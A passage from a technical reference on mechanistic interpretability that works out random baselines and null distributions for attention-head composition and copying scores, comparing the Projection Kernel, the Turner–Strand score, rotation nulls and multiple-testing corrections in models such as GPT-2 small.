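The score that Elhage and colleagues computed by mistake has a different baseline. For K-composition, the numerator was the norm of a 64 × 64 matrix such as W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T. If the weights have variance 1, each of the matrix's d_head² entries is a sum of d_head × d_model² uncorrelated products, so the matrix's expected squared norm is d_head³ × d_model².

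Elhage and colleagues give the faulty numerator but not the denominator, so the baseline depends on an assumption. If the denominator used the correct norms, the mean squared score would be about d_head/d_model², and a random pair would score about √d_head/d_model, or 0.010. If the library made the same swap in the denominator, it used the norms of W_K W_Q^T and W_V W_O, whose expected squares are d_head² × d_model. A random pair would then score about 1/√d_head, or 0.125, regardless of d_model. The second assumption seems more likely, since the QK and OV matrices are low-rank products of the kind the library was written to handle.

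Subtracting the correct baseline of 0.036 from the faulty scores would therefore put a typical random pair at −0.026 under the first assumption and at +0.089 under the second. Unrelated heads would seem to compose less than chance in the first case and more than chance in the second. Computing the random average with the same faulty library avoids both shifts.

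## Other measures of composition and their baselines

The random mean of the composition score, 1/√d_model, is the same for every pair of heads, but the highest score a pair can reach varies. If one head writes to exactly the 64 dimensions that another reads, all with equal strength, the pair scores only 0.125. Researchers have proposed measures that avoid this problem, each with a different baseline.

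### Dividing by the largest possible norm

Nick Turner and Jack Strand kept the numerator of the composition score and changed the denominator. Let σ_i be the singular values of the later head's matrix M and τ_i those of the earlier head's OV matrix B, both in descending order. Their score is

‖MB‖ / √(Σ_i σ_i² τ_i²).

The new denominator is the largest norm that MB can have given the singular values of M and B. The norm reaches this maximum when the two heads' singular directions match in order of strength, so the best possible alignment scores 1 for any pair. The norm can equal the usual denominator, ‖M‖‖B‖, only if each matrix has just one nonzero singular value.

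In the three-dimensional example above, the later head read two directions with strengths 3 and 1, and the earlier head wrote two with strengths 2 and 1. The norm of MB was 3.74. The new denominator is √(3² × 2² + 1² × 1²), or 6.08, so the score rises from 0.53 to 0.61.

The random baseline follows from the weights p_i and q_i, each head's squared singular values divided by their sum. The Turner–Strand score equals the composition score divided by √(Σ p_i q_i). Rotating the earlier head's written directions at random leaves this divisor unchanged, and the squared composition score still averages 1/d_model. The root-mean-square Turner–Strand score of a random pair is therefore

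1 / √(d_model × Σ p_i q_i).

If either head has 64 equal singular values, the sum is 1/64 regardless of the other head, and the baseline is √(d_head/d_model), or 0.29 in GPT-2 small. If the two heads have the same singular values, the sum is 1/k, where k is their effective rank, and the baseline is √(k/d_model). These results and the figures in the table are this report's own calculations.

| Singular values | Composition score, random baseline | Turner–Strand score, random baseline |
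|---|---|---|
| 64 equal in at least one head | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| those of Gaussian heads of size 64 | 0.036 | 0.27 |
| 10 equal in each head | 0.036 | 0.11 |
| 5 equal in each head | 0.036 | 0.08 |
| only one nonzero in each head | 0.036 | 0.036 |

A Turner–Strand score of 0.2 is thus below chance for two heads with flat singular values and about 2.5 times chance for two heads with five equal ones. Subtracting the same number from every pair's score, as Elhage and colleagues did for the composition score, would not work. Ranking pairs by the raw score is also risky, because two unrelated heads with flat singular values, which score 0.29, would rank above a five-direction pair that scores 0.24, three times its baseline.

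For a single pair, the new denominator doesn't change the evidence against chance. The two scores differ by a constant factor that rotations don't affect, so the same share of random rotations reaches the observed value. In the three-dimensional example, both scores are about 8 per cent below their baselines of 0.58 and 0.67. The Turner–Strand score also measures how close a pair comes to its own maximum.

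### The Projection Kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues discard the singular values. Their Projection Kernel compares the 64-dimensional subspace that the earlier head writes to with the one that the later head reads from to compute its queries, keys or values. For Q-composition, the kernel uses only the earlier head's W_O and the later head's W_Q, whereas the composition score also depends on W_V and W_K.

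The kernel uses principal angles. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the two that gave the first, and so on until no directions remain. With θ_i for the angles, the kernel is

PK = Σ_i cos² θ_i.

For two heads of size 64, the kernel runs from 0, when the subspaces are perpendicular, to 64, when they are identical. If both subspaces are spanned by axes from the same coordinate system, it counts the axes they share. To compute it, one puts an orthonormal basis for each subspace into the columns of a 768 × 64 matrix, giving U and U'. The singular values of the 64 × 64 matrix U^T U' are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. The kernel is the sum of their squares, which equals the squared Frobenius norm of U^T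 U'.

In the three-dimensional example, the two heads use planes that share a line and meet at about 53 degrees. The squared cosines are 1 and 0.36, so the kernel, which is their sum, is 1.36. Swapping the strengths of the two written directions lowers the composition score from 0.53 to 0.38 but leaves the kernel unchanged.

Yamagiwa and colleagues show that the kernel is a composition score in disguise. A projection matrix keeps the part of a vector that lies in a subspace and removes the rest, so all its nonzero singular values are 1. If P and P' project onto the two subspaces,

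PK = (d_head × composition score of P' and P)².

Dividing the kernel by 64 gives the squared Turner–Strand score of the same two projections (own calculation).

Their main criticism of the composition score is that a few directions with large singular values can determine the result. The terms in the sum fall off more gradually for the kernel's top-scoring pairs. Whether this is an advantage depends on the question, because the kernel counts a direction with a tiny singular value as much as the strongest one, even though that direction contributes almost nothing to the head's output.

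The averages suggest that the weights contain useful information. Across the same-type pairs whose composition scores average 0.05, the kernel averages 7.65, or 1.43 times the value for random subspaces. Even allowing for rounding, the squared composition score is on average at least 1.55 times its random value (own calculation). The directions that heads share therefore tend to have above-average weight, which the kernel cannot measure.

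They also object that the composition score depends on how the product is split. For any invertible 768 × 768 matrix A, the matrices MA and A⁻¹B have the same product as M and B but generally a different score. This is true, but the Projection Kernel changes too, because A can change the angles between the subspaces (own calculation). Neither measure changes if A is a rotation.

### The overlap of random subspaces

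Yamagiwa and colleagues find the kernel's baseline by rotating the space so that one subspace lies along the first 64 coordinate axes. The kernel then equals the sum of the squared entries in a 64 × 64 corner of a random 768 × 768 orthogonal matrix. Each squared entry averages 1/768, so the kernel's mean is 64²/768. They compare this to choosing 64 of 768 boxes at random twice and counting the boxes chosen both times.

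The entries are not independent, since every row and column of an orthogonal matrix has length 1. Taking this into account, they approximate the distribution as normal with

mean = d_head² / d_model

variance = 2 d_head² (d_model − d_head)² / (d_model² (d_model − 1)(d_model + 2)).

For GPT-2 small, the mean is 5.33 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so 95 per cent of random pairs fall between 5.12 and 5.54. Treating the entries as independent would give a slightly larger standard deviation, 0.12, which fitted a simulation of 100,000 random pairs less well than the formula above.

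Unlike the baseline of the composition score, this one depends on head size. In a larger model with heads of size 128 and a stream of width 4,096, random subspaces have an average kernel of 4 out of a possible 128 (own calculation). A kernel of 5 would therefore be above chance in that model but below chance in GPT-2 small.

The null distribution is very narrow compared with the scale of 0 to 64. If two heads share one direction exactly and their other 63 directions are random, the kernel averages about 6.2, which is roughly eight standard deviations above the null mean but less than a tenth of the maximum (own calculation). Such a pair clearly differs from random subspaces, but the kernel does not measure how much either head uses the shared direction.

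Yamagiwa and colleagues used this null distribution to compare different kinds of weights. They paired each of the earlier head's four matrices with each of the later head's four, giving 16 pairings. For each pairing, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the kernel's distribution in GPT-2 small and the null distribution. KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. The table lists the earlier head's matrix first in each pairing.

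| Pairings | What they compare | Divergence from random |
|---|---|---|
| OQ, OK, OV | what one head writes and what a later head reads | large |
| QQ, KK, VV, OO | the same matrix in two heads | large, with QQ the largest of all |
| QK, KQ | one head's queries and another's keys | large |
| QV, KV, VQ, VK | queries or keys and values | small |
| QO, KO, VO | what one head reads and what a later head writes | small, with VO the smallest of all |

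The VO result makes sense because information doesn't flow from a later head's output back to an earlier head's values. But a large divergence isn't evidence of communication between heads, since QQ has the largest divergence and doesn't describe a connection between them.

The divergence also doesn't show the direction of a difference, so it would be large even if heads avoided one another's subspaces. It grows quickly with the difference between the means because the null distribution is narrow. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.11, a difference of 0.11 between the means gives a divergence of 0.5, and a difference of 1.1, which is under 2 per cent of the kernel's range, gives 50 (own calculation).

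### Detecting the heads of a known circuit

The Projection Kernel and the composition score mostly agree on which pairs of heads are more closely related. Across all pairs in GPT-2 small, their rank correlations are between 0.84 and 0.89 for the three types of composition. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Selecting pairs for a high value on either measure is enough to lower the correlation, but the highest-scoring pairs do differ between the two measures.

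Yamagiwa and colleagues tested which selection is better on heads with known roles. The roles come mainly from indirect object identification (IOI), the two-name task that Adhikari also used, though Yamagiwa and colleagues used full sentences. After "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads that GPT-2 small uses for this. Yamagiwa and colleagues revised that list by measuring attention patterns on repeated random tokens, adding 12 heads and removing three, which left 36 of the model's 144 heads.

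They ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers by each measure and worked down the ranking. At each point, precision is the share of the heads found so far that are among the 36 listed heads, and recall is the share of those 36 found so far. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) summarises the ranking, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

| Measure | Q-composition | K-composition | V-composition | Average, GPT-2 small | Average, BLOOM-560M | Average, Qwen2-0.5B |
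|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 | 0.147 | 0.091 |

Precision and recall here count heads, not pairs. Every head belongs to 132 of the pairs, so a random ranking finds listed and unlisted heads at the same rate, and the expected precision is 36/144, or 25 per cent. The area under the precision-recall curve is slightly higher on average, about 0.27, because the first few heads can give a very high precision by luck. Its standard deviation is roughly 0.04 (own calculations, counting each head once, when it first appears). If the measures counted pairs instead, chance would be about 6 per cent if both heads had to be on the list and 44 per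 cent if one was enough.

The composition score's average of 0.265 is no better than chance. It is above chance only for K-composition, by nearly two standard deviations. The Projection Kernel is about four standard deviations above chance for Q- and K-composition, but not clearly above it for V-composition.

The last two rows of the table show that chance is too low a baseline. Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity are general measures of how similar two matrices are. Both depend only on the lengths of the columns within each matrix and the angles between them, so rotating one head's matrix in the residual stream and leaving the other alone doesn't change either measure (own calculation). They therefore can't detect whether a later head reads what an earlier head writes, but in GPT-2 small they outperform the composition score on average and the Projection Kernel on V-composition.

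Depth may explain this, since Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the top pairs on these two measures were concentrated in late layers. In the last two layers, 10 of the 24 heads are on the list, compared with 26 of the other 120 (own count). A measure that only favours late layers would therefore beat a random ranking. The two measures are more useful as controls than as competitors to the Projection Kernel, which still does clearly better than both on Q- and K-composition.

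The same control is useful for the other two models, whose chance levels are their own shares of annotated heads rather than GPT-2's 25 per cent. In BLOOM-560M, the Projection Kernel scores 0.268 against about 0.15 for the control measures, while the composition score is slightly below them. In Qwen2-0.5B, the kernel's average is nearly three times that of the control measures, and the composition score's average is about twice that of the control measures.

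In a second test, Yamagiwa and colleagues checked whether heads with the same role have similar weights. They ranked pairs of heads by the similarity of their query, key, value or output matrices, and counted a pair as a hit if both heads had the same role. The average area was 0.047 for the Projection Kernel and 0.013 for the composition score, with a chance level of about 0.001 (own calculation). Induction heads account for most of the difference. Without them, the averages are 0.017 and 0.012. The composition score does better for previous-token heads.

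An important objection to both tests is that the annotations are based on one task. The composition score may detect connections that this task doesn't involve, and the tests would count them as errors. Yamagiwa and colleagues raise this objection themselves and suggest repeating the tests on other tasks with known circuits, such as completing Python docstrings.

Their own results contain an example of this problem. The Projection Kernel gave unusually high values to many pairs that include head 7 in layer 4, which isn't among the 36. They then found that this head often attends to its own position, as some heads in the first layers do. The head is a hub in the kernel's ranking, but it lowers the kernel's precision in the detection test.

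### Composition of single singular directions

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) kept the composition score but applied it to parts of a head. They had first tried the ordinary score on GPT-2 small and found it too noisy to interpret. Heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than other heads.

They then used the singular value decomposition to score the 64 components of an OV matrix separately. With a later head, the component that writes in direction w_j has the squared score

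c_j² = Σ_i p_i cos²(r_i, w_j),

and the squared score of the whole head is the average of these values weighted by q_j (own calculation). A strong connection through one direction can therefore disappear in the average. If one of 64 equally strong components scores 0.2 and the rest are at the random level of 0.036, the whole head scores only 0.044. That is easy to miss when trained heads vary for many other reasons.

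Merullo and colleagues studied heads from the IOI circuit. A mover head copies a name to the output, and inhibition heads in earlier layers make it attend less to the repeated name. One of the 64 components in inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) scored five standard deviations above their average for the connection to mover head 9.9. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant component. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two components.

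None of these comparisons uses random weights. The five standard deviations describe the spread among the components of one trained head, and the other comparisons are with other trained heads. In a random baseline, a single direction has the same root-mean-square score as a whole head, 0.036, but its score varies much more because it is not averaged over written directions. If the later head reads 64 directions equally strongly, the standard deviation is about 0.003, compared with 0.0004 for the whole head (own calculations).

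Under this baseline, the probability that any of 64 random components scores five standard deviations above the other components' average is well under 1 per cent, even if the later head reads only one direction (own calculation). Merullo and colleagues also ran the model with one component removed at a time and measured how much more the mover head attended to the correct name than to the repeated one. Removing the component with the highest composition score generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, but had little effect for one of the four inhibition heads.

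The baseline matters more when searching for unknown connections. Merullo and colleagues took the highest-scoring component of every head before layer 9 and looked for strong connections to the queries of head 9.9, in effect searching 6,912 components. By chance, the best of these would score about 0.05 if head 9.9 reads 64 directions equally, and about 0.14 if it reads only one (own calculations). The search found four heads that earlier work had not linked to copying. Ruling out chance for any of them would require the singular values of head 9.9's QK matrix.

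The method found no outlying components for K-composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. This is probably because an induction head has to match a token's identity, which takes many directions, while the inhibition signal mainly has to distinguish the first name from the second. The Projection Kernel is better suited to broad connections because it adds up overlap across all 64 directions. It gives high scores to K-composition from head 4.11 to induction heads, whereas a single shared direction would raise the score by less than 1.

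## Which random model to compare against

At least seven random models can supply a null distribution. Each keeps some properties of the trained network and randomises the rest.

| Random model | How to generate it | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialisation | draw W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O as the model's developers did before training | shapes and rank | Does the head differ from an untrained one? |
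| Matched Gaussian entries | draw each of the four matrices with the mean and variance of the trained one | also the average size of the weights | Does more than the size of the weights matter? |
| Shuffled entries | permute the entries within each trained matrix | also the exact set of weights | Does the arrangement of the weights matter? |
| Rotation null | keep the singular values and draw random singular directions | singular values | Do the directions line up better than chance for a head this uneven? |
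| Random head in the trained model | replace one head and leave the rest alone | embeddings and all other heads | Does the head fit its surroundings better than a random one would? |
| The model's other heads | rank the head among them | whatever training gives every head | Is this head unusual for the model? |
| Other training seeds | train again from different random starting weights | architecture, data and training method | Does training produce such a head reliably? |

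### Random entries

Fresh Gaussian weights, matched Gaussian entries and shuffled entries give nearly the same null distributions for the copying and composition scores, so there is little to gain from running all three. Neither score depends on the overall scale of a matrix, so matching the variance changes nothing, and matching the mean changes little if the mean is close to zero. Shuffling keeps any unusually large weights but scatters them, which makes little difference to the eigenvalues and singular values of a large matrix unless a few entries hold much of the total weight.

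Shuffling the weights is more useful for examining the singular values themselves. If a trained matrix has a few dominant singular values and its shuffled copy does not, the dominant values come from how the weights are arranged rather than from a few large weights.

A freshly initialised baseline has to use the same initialisation recipe as the model being studied. Most recipes draw independent weights that are symmetric around zero, and the differences between these recipes matter little. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) notes that Glorot initialisation, a common recipe, gives the same distribution of singular values as plain Gaussian weights. But *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023) proposes a recipe for image models in which the product of the value and output matrices starts with a negative diagonal. The paper suggests that this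 lets a layer subtract neighbouring parts of an image from one another, as an edge detector does.

Under this recipe, the copying score is negative before any training. Suppose a layer has a single head as wide as the residual stream, and its OV matrix is a Ginibre matrix minus r times the identity, where r is the radius of the Ginibre disc. The eigenvalues then fill a disc that lies to the left of zero and touches it, and the score is about −0.88 (own calculation). An analyst who compared the trained head with ordinary Gaussian weights would conclude that it had learned to suppress tokens, when it might have learned nothing.

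### The control in MAPS

Elhelo and Geva used random matrices to check the 15 per cent threshold in MAPS, their method for finding heads that implement a relation such as country to capital. They were concerned that heads might pass such a low threshold because of similarities between token embeddings rather than anything in the head. For each layer, they drew as many random matrices as the layer has heads. Each matrix had the shape of an OV matrix, with entries drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of that layer's OV matrices. They kept the trained embeddings, so the control places random heads with matched Gaussian entries in the trained model.

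In five of the six models, none of the random matrices passed as a relation head. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. If trained heads passed by chance at the same rate, chance would account for about 2 per cent of the 250. The result for Llama-3.1 70B is stronger, because its 80 layers of 64 heads imply 5,120 random matrices, none of which passed (own calculations).

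Elhelo and Geva's random matrices do not seem to have the low rank of real heads. They describe drawing every entry of the full-size matrix independently from a Gaussian, which gives a rank of 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, whereas a head's OV matrix has rank at most 64. A histogram of the entries would not reveal the difference. The blog post *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads* simulated products of random low-rank factors and found that their entries look almost perfectly Gaussian, while their singular values drop to zero after the first d_head.

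For a single pair of tokens, rank doesn't affect the chance of a hit. A random matrix with mean zero, whether full-rank or low-rank, sends the first token's vector in a uniformly random direction, so the second token is equally likely to be among the top-scoring ones (own calculation, like the rest of this paragraph and the next). But a head passes only if it gets many pairs right, and low rank makes the results for different pairs more correlated. A low-rank head maps each token to 64 numbers, and two tokens with perpendicular embeddings typically end up with a cosine of about ±0.125 between them, compared with ±0.025 for a full-rank matrix. Hits therefore cluster more in low-rank heads, which makes very high and very low counts more common.

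The control probably understates the number of random heads that would pass, although the gap between 250 and 5 leaves a lot of room for error. Uneven singular values could add false positives, because a head dominated by one direction sends every token to nearly the same output, up to sign. Such a head could pass on a relation in which many words share a target, such as noun to pronoun, just by favouring "they".

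The same shortcut would be much worse for the scores in this reference. The standard deviation of copying scores is about 0.0009 for full-size Gaussian matrices of width 1,600, compared with 0.023 for random heads of size 64. Using the full-size matrices would make a score of 0.02 look more than 20 standard deviations from chance, when it is less than one. Composition scores have the same problem, as the comparison of full-size matrices with random heads showed. Whichever distribution the entries come from, the baseline should sample W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, not their products.

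### The rotation null

The rotation null tests only the directions that a head reads and writes. Randomly rotating the directions that the earlier head writes gives the baseline for a composition score, as before, and the same operation works for the copying score of W_OV. A quicker method for the copying score is to fill a 64 × 64 matrix with independent Gaussian numbers, multiply each row by a different one of the head's singular values, and compute the eigenvalues of the result.

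Suppose the OV matrix of a trained head in GPT-2 small has three singular values equal to 10 and 61 equal to 1, and the QK matrix of a later head has the same singular values. Each matrix then has an effective rank of 4.3. Suppose also that the pair has a K-composition score of 0.045 and the earlier head has a copying score of 0.08. The table compares these scores with Gaussian heads of size 64 and with the rotation null (own calculations). The copying figures for the rotation null are approximate because they use a formula for large matrices.

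| | Gaussian heads | Rotation null |
|---|---|---|
| Composition score of 0.045, distance from the mean | 20 standard deviations | 1.6 standard deviations |
| Random pairs that score at least 0.045 | practically none | 6 per cent |
| Copying score of 0.08, distance from zero | 3.3 standard deviations | 1.7 standard deviations |
| Random heads at least that far from zero | 0.09 per cent | 9 per cent |

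Both results are correct. The heads clearly differ from untrained ones in how unevenly they spread their weight. But among random pairs with the same unevenness, one in 16 has directions that line up at least as well. An analyst who used only Gaussian heads for comparison might report a connection between the two heads that the evidence doesn't support.

The rotation null widens the copying score's distribution much less than the composition score's. The composition score uses squared singular values, so the three strong directions account for 83 per cent of each head's weight. The copying score sums the eigenvalues' absolute values without squaring them, and here most of the sum comes from the 61 weak directions. The null becomes very wide only when the weak directions almost vanish. If a head had just two nonzero singular values of equal size, 49 per cent of random rotations would give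 it a copying score at least 0.6 from zero (own calculation).

A head may still do something even if its score falls inside the rotation null. Training may have concentrated the head's weight for a good reason, and this null keeps that concentration fixed.

### Singular values of trained attention matrices

The choice between Gaussian heads and the rotation null matters only if trained singular values are uneven. Most studies compare trained singular values with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the singular value distribution of a large matrix with independent entries, including its upper and lower limits. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* found that the singular values of a small network's weights follow this law closely at initialisation, and that most of them follow a modified version after training.

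In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) applied the law to BERT, Pythia and Llama. In all three, the query matrices had larger outliers and departed more from the law than the attention-output matrices (W_O), which stayed close to random. In Pythia, the value matrices developed strong outliers late in training, mainly in layers nearer the output. These results suggest that the Gaussian baseline is less suitable for QK matrices than for OV matrices, since W_O contributes little unevenness.

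However, Staats and colleagues analysed the matrices of whole layers, which combine the weights of all heads, and a whole layer can look random while one of its heads does not. In GPT-2 small, a layer's output matrix is 768 × 768, and each head's share of it is 768 × 64. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the largest singular value of a random matrix is 55 times the standard deviation of its entries at the layer's size and 36 times at the head's size. A head could therefore have a singular value about 1.5 times its own random maximum without producing an outlier in the layer (own calculation).

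There is less evidence on individual heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed an effective rank for each head's four matrices in GPT-2 small. The averages were fairly close to the maximum of 64, but some heads were noticeably lower, particularly in W_O. Their entropy-based formula doesn't square the singular values, so it is much less sensitive to a few strong directions. For the invented head above, it gives 43 instead of 4.3 (own calculation). A head can therefore have an effective rank near 64 on their scale and still have a composition score that depends on a few directions.

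The blog post *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* uses the same formula for effective rank as this reference and compares each head's QK matrix with simulated products of random factors. In GPT-2 small, most heads were close to the random prediction. The exceptions were mainly in early layers, where some heads had one or two dominant directions. Larger models had lower effective ranks. The post is marked as work in progress, but if its results hold, Gaussian heads are a reasonable baseline for most QK matrices in GPT-2 small and a poor one for its early layers and for larger models.

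The Gaussian baseline fits worst for heads with a low effective rank. These heads are few, but they have the widest null distributions, so they are more likely than others to reach very high scores by chance. An analyst who starts from the highest-scoring pairs in a model will therefore tend to select them.

A random-matrix threshold also needs checking on random matrices. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) counted singular values above an estimated Marchenko–Pastur limit in 11 models and treated them as learned structure. BERT's query matrices averaged 275 such values out of 768, or 36 per cent. But their method of estimating the limit from the median sets it too low for square matrices. Assuming they used the usual formula, about 31 per cent of the singular values of a purely random square matrix would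 exceed a limit estimated this way (own calculation). The counts are therefore poor evidence of how much learned structure a matrix contains.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the matrix's shape. It falls to about 13 per cent for a random matrix four times as wide as it is tall (own calculation). The value matrices in LLaMA-3 8B have this shape, and 21 per cent of their singular values exceeded the limit, compared with 34 per cent for the square ones in LLaMA-2 7B. Relative to random matrices of the same shape, the LLaMA-3 matrices have a larger excess than the LLaMA-2 ones, although Dewage and colleagues conclude that the LLaMA-3 matrices have less structure.

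### Structure that training gives every head

A head may differ from its initialisation only in ways shared by every head in the model. Comparing it with fresh weights or the rotation null cannot reveal this, because both baselines draw directions from the whole residual stream, not mainly from the parts the trained model uses.

*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager et al., 2025) shows how such common structure can arise. When token j helps to predict token i, training changes the QK matrix by a multiple of x_i x_j^T, where x_i and x_j are the vectors at the two positions. Each update is therefore built from vectors in the residual stream. Heads in the same layer receive the same vectors, so training can pull them all towards the same directions.

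The results of Staats and colleagues fit this account. They compared the directions that the query, key and value matrices read most strongly with the directions in which the layer's input varies most. The two sets of directions overlapped substantially for singular values outside the Marchenko–Pastur range and much less for those inside it.

Dewage and colleagues found shared directions that persist across layers. They measured how much weight each query, key, value and output matrix gives to each coordinate of the residual stream, and flagged coordinates more than four standard deviations above the average. In LLaMA-2 7B, they flagged coordinate 2533 in the query matrices of all 32 layers, the key matrices of 12 and the output matrices of 13. They flagged coordinate 1512 in all 32 output matrices. Unlike the counts of singular values, this pattern would practically never occur by chance,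 because with random weights every coordinate is equally likely to be flagged in each layer.

Even a slight excess of weight on the same coordinate in every head raises composition scores throughout a model. Suppose each head has a fraction f of its squared weight on that coordinate and the rest spread evenly at random over the others. The mean squared score is then f² + (1 − f)²/767 instead of 1/768. With f at 2 per cent, the typical score rises from 0.036 to 0.041, about ten standard deviations above the mean for Gaussian heads. With f at 10 per cent, it rises to 0.105 (own calculations). Almost every pair of heads in such a model would score significantly higher than pairs at initialisation.

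Symmetry is another common product of training. Saponati and colleagues compared the symmetric part of W_QK, which gives a pair of vectors the same score in either order, with the antisymmetric part, whose score changes sign when the vectors swap places. The two parts balance at initialisation. Training made the matrices more symmetric in encoder-only models such as BERT, which predict a missing token from the text on both sides. The effect was smaller in decoder-only models such as GPT, which predict the next token, but a few columns of W_QK became much larger than the rest. They found these differences in language, vision and audio models.

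A perfectly symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, while a random head of size 64 has about seven real ones. In an encoder-only model, a QK matrix with 40 real eigenvalues may be typical, but an analyst might take it for a sign of a special function. Similarly, the large columns in decoder-only models raise the K-composition score of any earlier head that writes to the corresponding coordinates, because those coordinates strongly influence the keys. However, Saponati and colleagues measured whole layers, so their results do not show how much individual heads vary.

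The model's other heads are the natural comparison for structure of this kind, because they share whatever training gives every head. The comparison should probably be with heads at a similar depth, since weights change a great deal from early to late layers. The number of comparison heads limits how small the p-value can be. With the 143 other heads in GPT-2 small, the minimum is 1/144, or about 0.007, and with the 11 others in the same layer it is 1/12.

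Comparing a head with the others in its model cannot identify a function that most of them share. In the one-layer model where 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy, an ordinary copying head would rank in the middle. Comparing it with randomly initialized weights shows that it copies, and the other heads' scores show that copying is common in that model.

Yamagiwa and colleagues want a Projection Kernel baseline built from observed weights, because their theoretical null fits the observed spread poorly. The rotation null cannot provide one. The kernel ignores singular values, so rotating the subspaces at random reproduces the theoretical distribution.

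One option is to compare against the pairing that the random-matrix null fits best, an earlier head's values with a later head's output. No information passes between them, so any overlap reflects general properties of the weights. An analyst could count how many of these pairs overlap at least as much as the pair under study. This would account for the observed spread in overlap, but not for directions that heads use mainly for writing or for forming queries.

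Retraining the model with different seeds is better for testing whether a finding is reproducible than for deciding whether a score exceeds chance. Head 5 in layer 3 of one run has no particular counterpart in another, so one has to compare the highest score in each run, or the number of heads above some level. If every run produces a head with a copying score near 0.6, the score is not an accident of one initialisation. It would be typical of a null distribution built from those runs, but that does not make it less meaningful. This baseline also takes the most compute, since each comparison requires a full training run.

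### Weight preprocessing

Yamagiwa and colleagues' composition scores for GPT-2 small changed under a simplification that folds the learned weights of layer normalisation into W_Q, W_K and W_V, and removes from W_O the component that layer normalisation would subtract anyway.

They listed the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each of Q-, K- and V-composition before and after. Of these 60 pairs, only 16 stayed on the lists, 11 of them for V-composition. With the Projection Kernel, 57 stayed. They take this as evidence that the composition score is sensitive to how the weights are written, while the kernel captures more intrinsic properties of the heads.

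The result may be better evidence about the original weights than about the score. Doubling layer normalisation's learned weight and bias for one coordinate, and halving the matching columns of W_Q, W_K and W_V, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. This would change a composition score computed from the original weights but not one computed from the folded weights (own calculation). Folding removes this arbitrary choice of scale, which is a good reason to prefer it. Folding also affects the evidence on shared coordinates, because a large column in an unfolded query or key matrix may only compensate for a small normalisation weight.

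Analysts may be using different weights without realising it. TransformerLens 2.16.1 (June 2025) applied the simplification by default when loading a model. Version 3.0.0 (April 2026) added a loader that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the simplification, and version 4.0.0 (September 2026) removed the old loader. The same analysis can therefore give different scores under different versions. Reported scores should include the version and preprocessing used, and the trained and random heads need the same preprocessing.

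### Grouped-query attention

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share a W_K and a W_V but each head has its own W_Q and W_O. In LLaMA-3 8B, each layer has 32 heads in 8 groups of four.

Sharing W_K between heads reduces the number of independent comparisons. Two layers of LLaMA-3 8B have 1,024 pairs of heads between them, but the Projection Kernel for K-composition can take only 256 different values, because it depends on the later head only through W_K. If a random W_K aligns by chance with an earlier head's output, all four pairs that share it score high. Yamagiwa and colleagues found such ties in Qwen2-0.5B and left the model out of their search for hub heads. The composition score also uses W_Q, so the four scores would differ but would not be independent.

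A random model should share key and value matrices among heads in the same way as the trained model. For fresh weights, this means drawing 8 key matrices and 8 value matrices per layer and using each for four heads. *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads* does the equivalent for trained weights by repeating each key matrix before computing W_QK. In a rotation null for K- or V-composition, the heads in a group should keep their shared directions. The easiest way to ensure this is to rotate the earlier head's output rather than the later heads' weights.

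Choosing a random model takes less care for copying scores. Changing the sign of one head's W_O reverses the sign of that head's score without affecting the other three, so the signs of random scores within a group are still independent (own calculation).

Elhelo and Geva report that in Llama-3.1, heads in the same group, which share a value matrix W_V, often implement the same or similar relations. Sharing W_V would not produce this by itself, because two random heads with the same W_V but different output matrices W_O would turn the same 64 numbers into unrelated outputs, and so promote unrelated tokens (own calculation). If grouped heads agree more often than other heads in the same layer, training must have given them similar output matrices as well.

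## From a score above the baseline to a claim about a head

A comparison with random weights can rule out chance as the explanation for a high score. To claim that a head copies, or that it feeds a particular later head, an analyst also needs to correct for the number of heads searched, gauge how large the effect is, and gather evidence from the running model.

### Running the test

The analyst should choose the score, the random model and the weight preprocessing before looking at any results. Each has several defensible options, and someone who tries them all and publishes the most striking result has run many more tests than readers will see.

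The next step is to find how often random weights score at least as high as the trained head. For the copying score of W_OV in GPT-2 small, the null distribution is nearly normal with a standard deviation of 0.024, so a formula is enough to calculate this frequency. The Bonferroni correction then divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 144 heads and an overall rate of 5 per cent, each head gets 0.035 per cent, which puts the threshold 3.6 standard deviations from zero, at a copying score of ±0.086 (own calculation, as are the other thresholds in this section). A head that scores 0.08 would easily pass a single test against Gaussian heads, but not the corrected test for 144 heads.

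Composition scores involve far more tests. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers with 144 pairs of heads each, or 9,504 head pairs in total. With three types of composition, that makes 28,512 tests, so the allowed false-alarm rate per test is 0.05/28,512, or about one in 570,000. For a normal distribution, the corresponding threshold is about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean.

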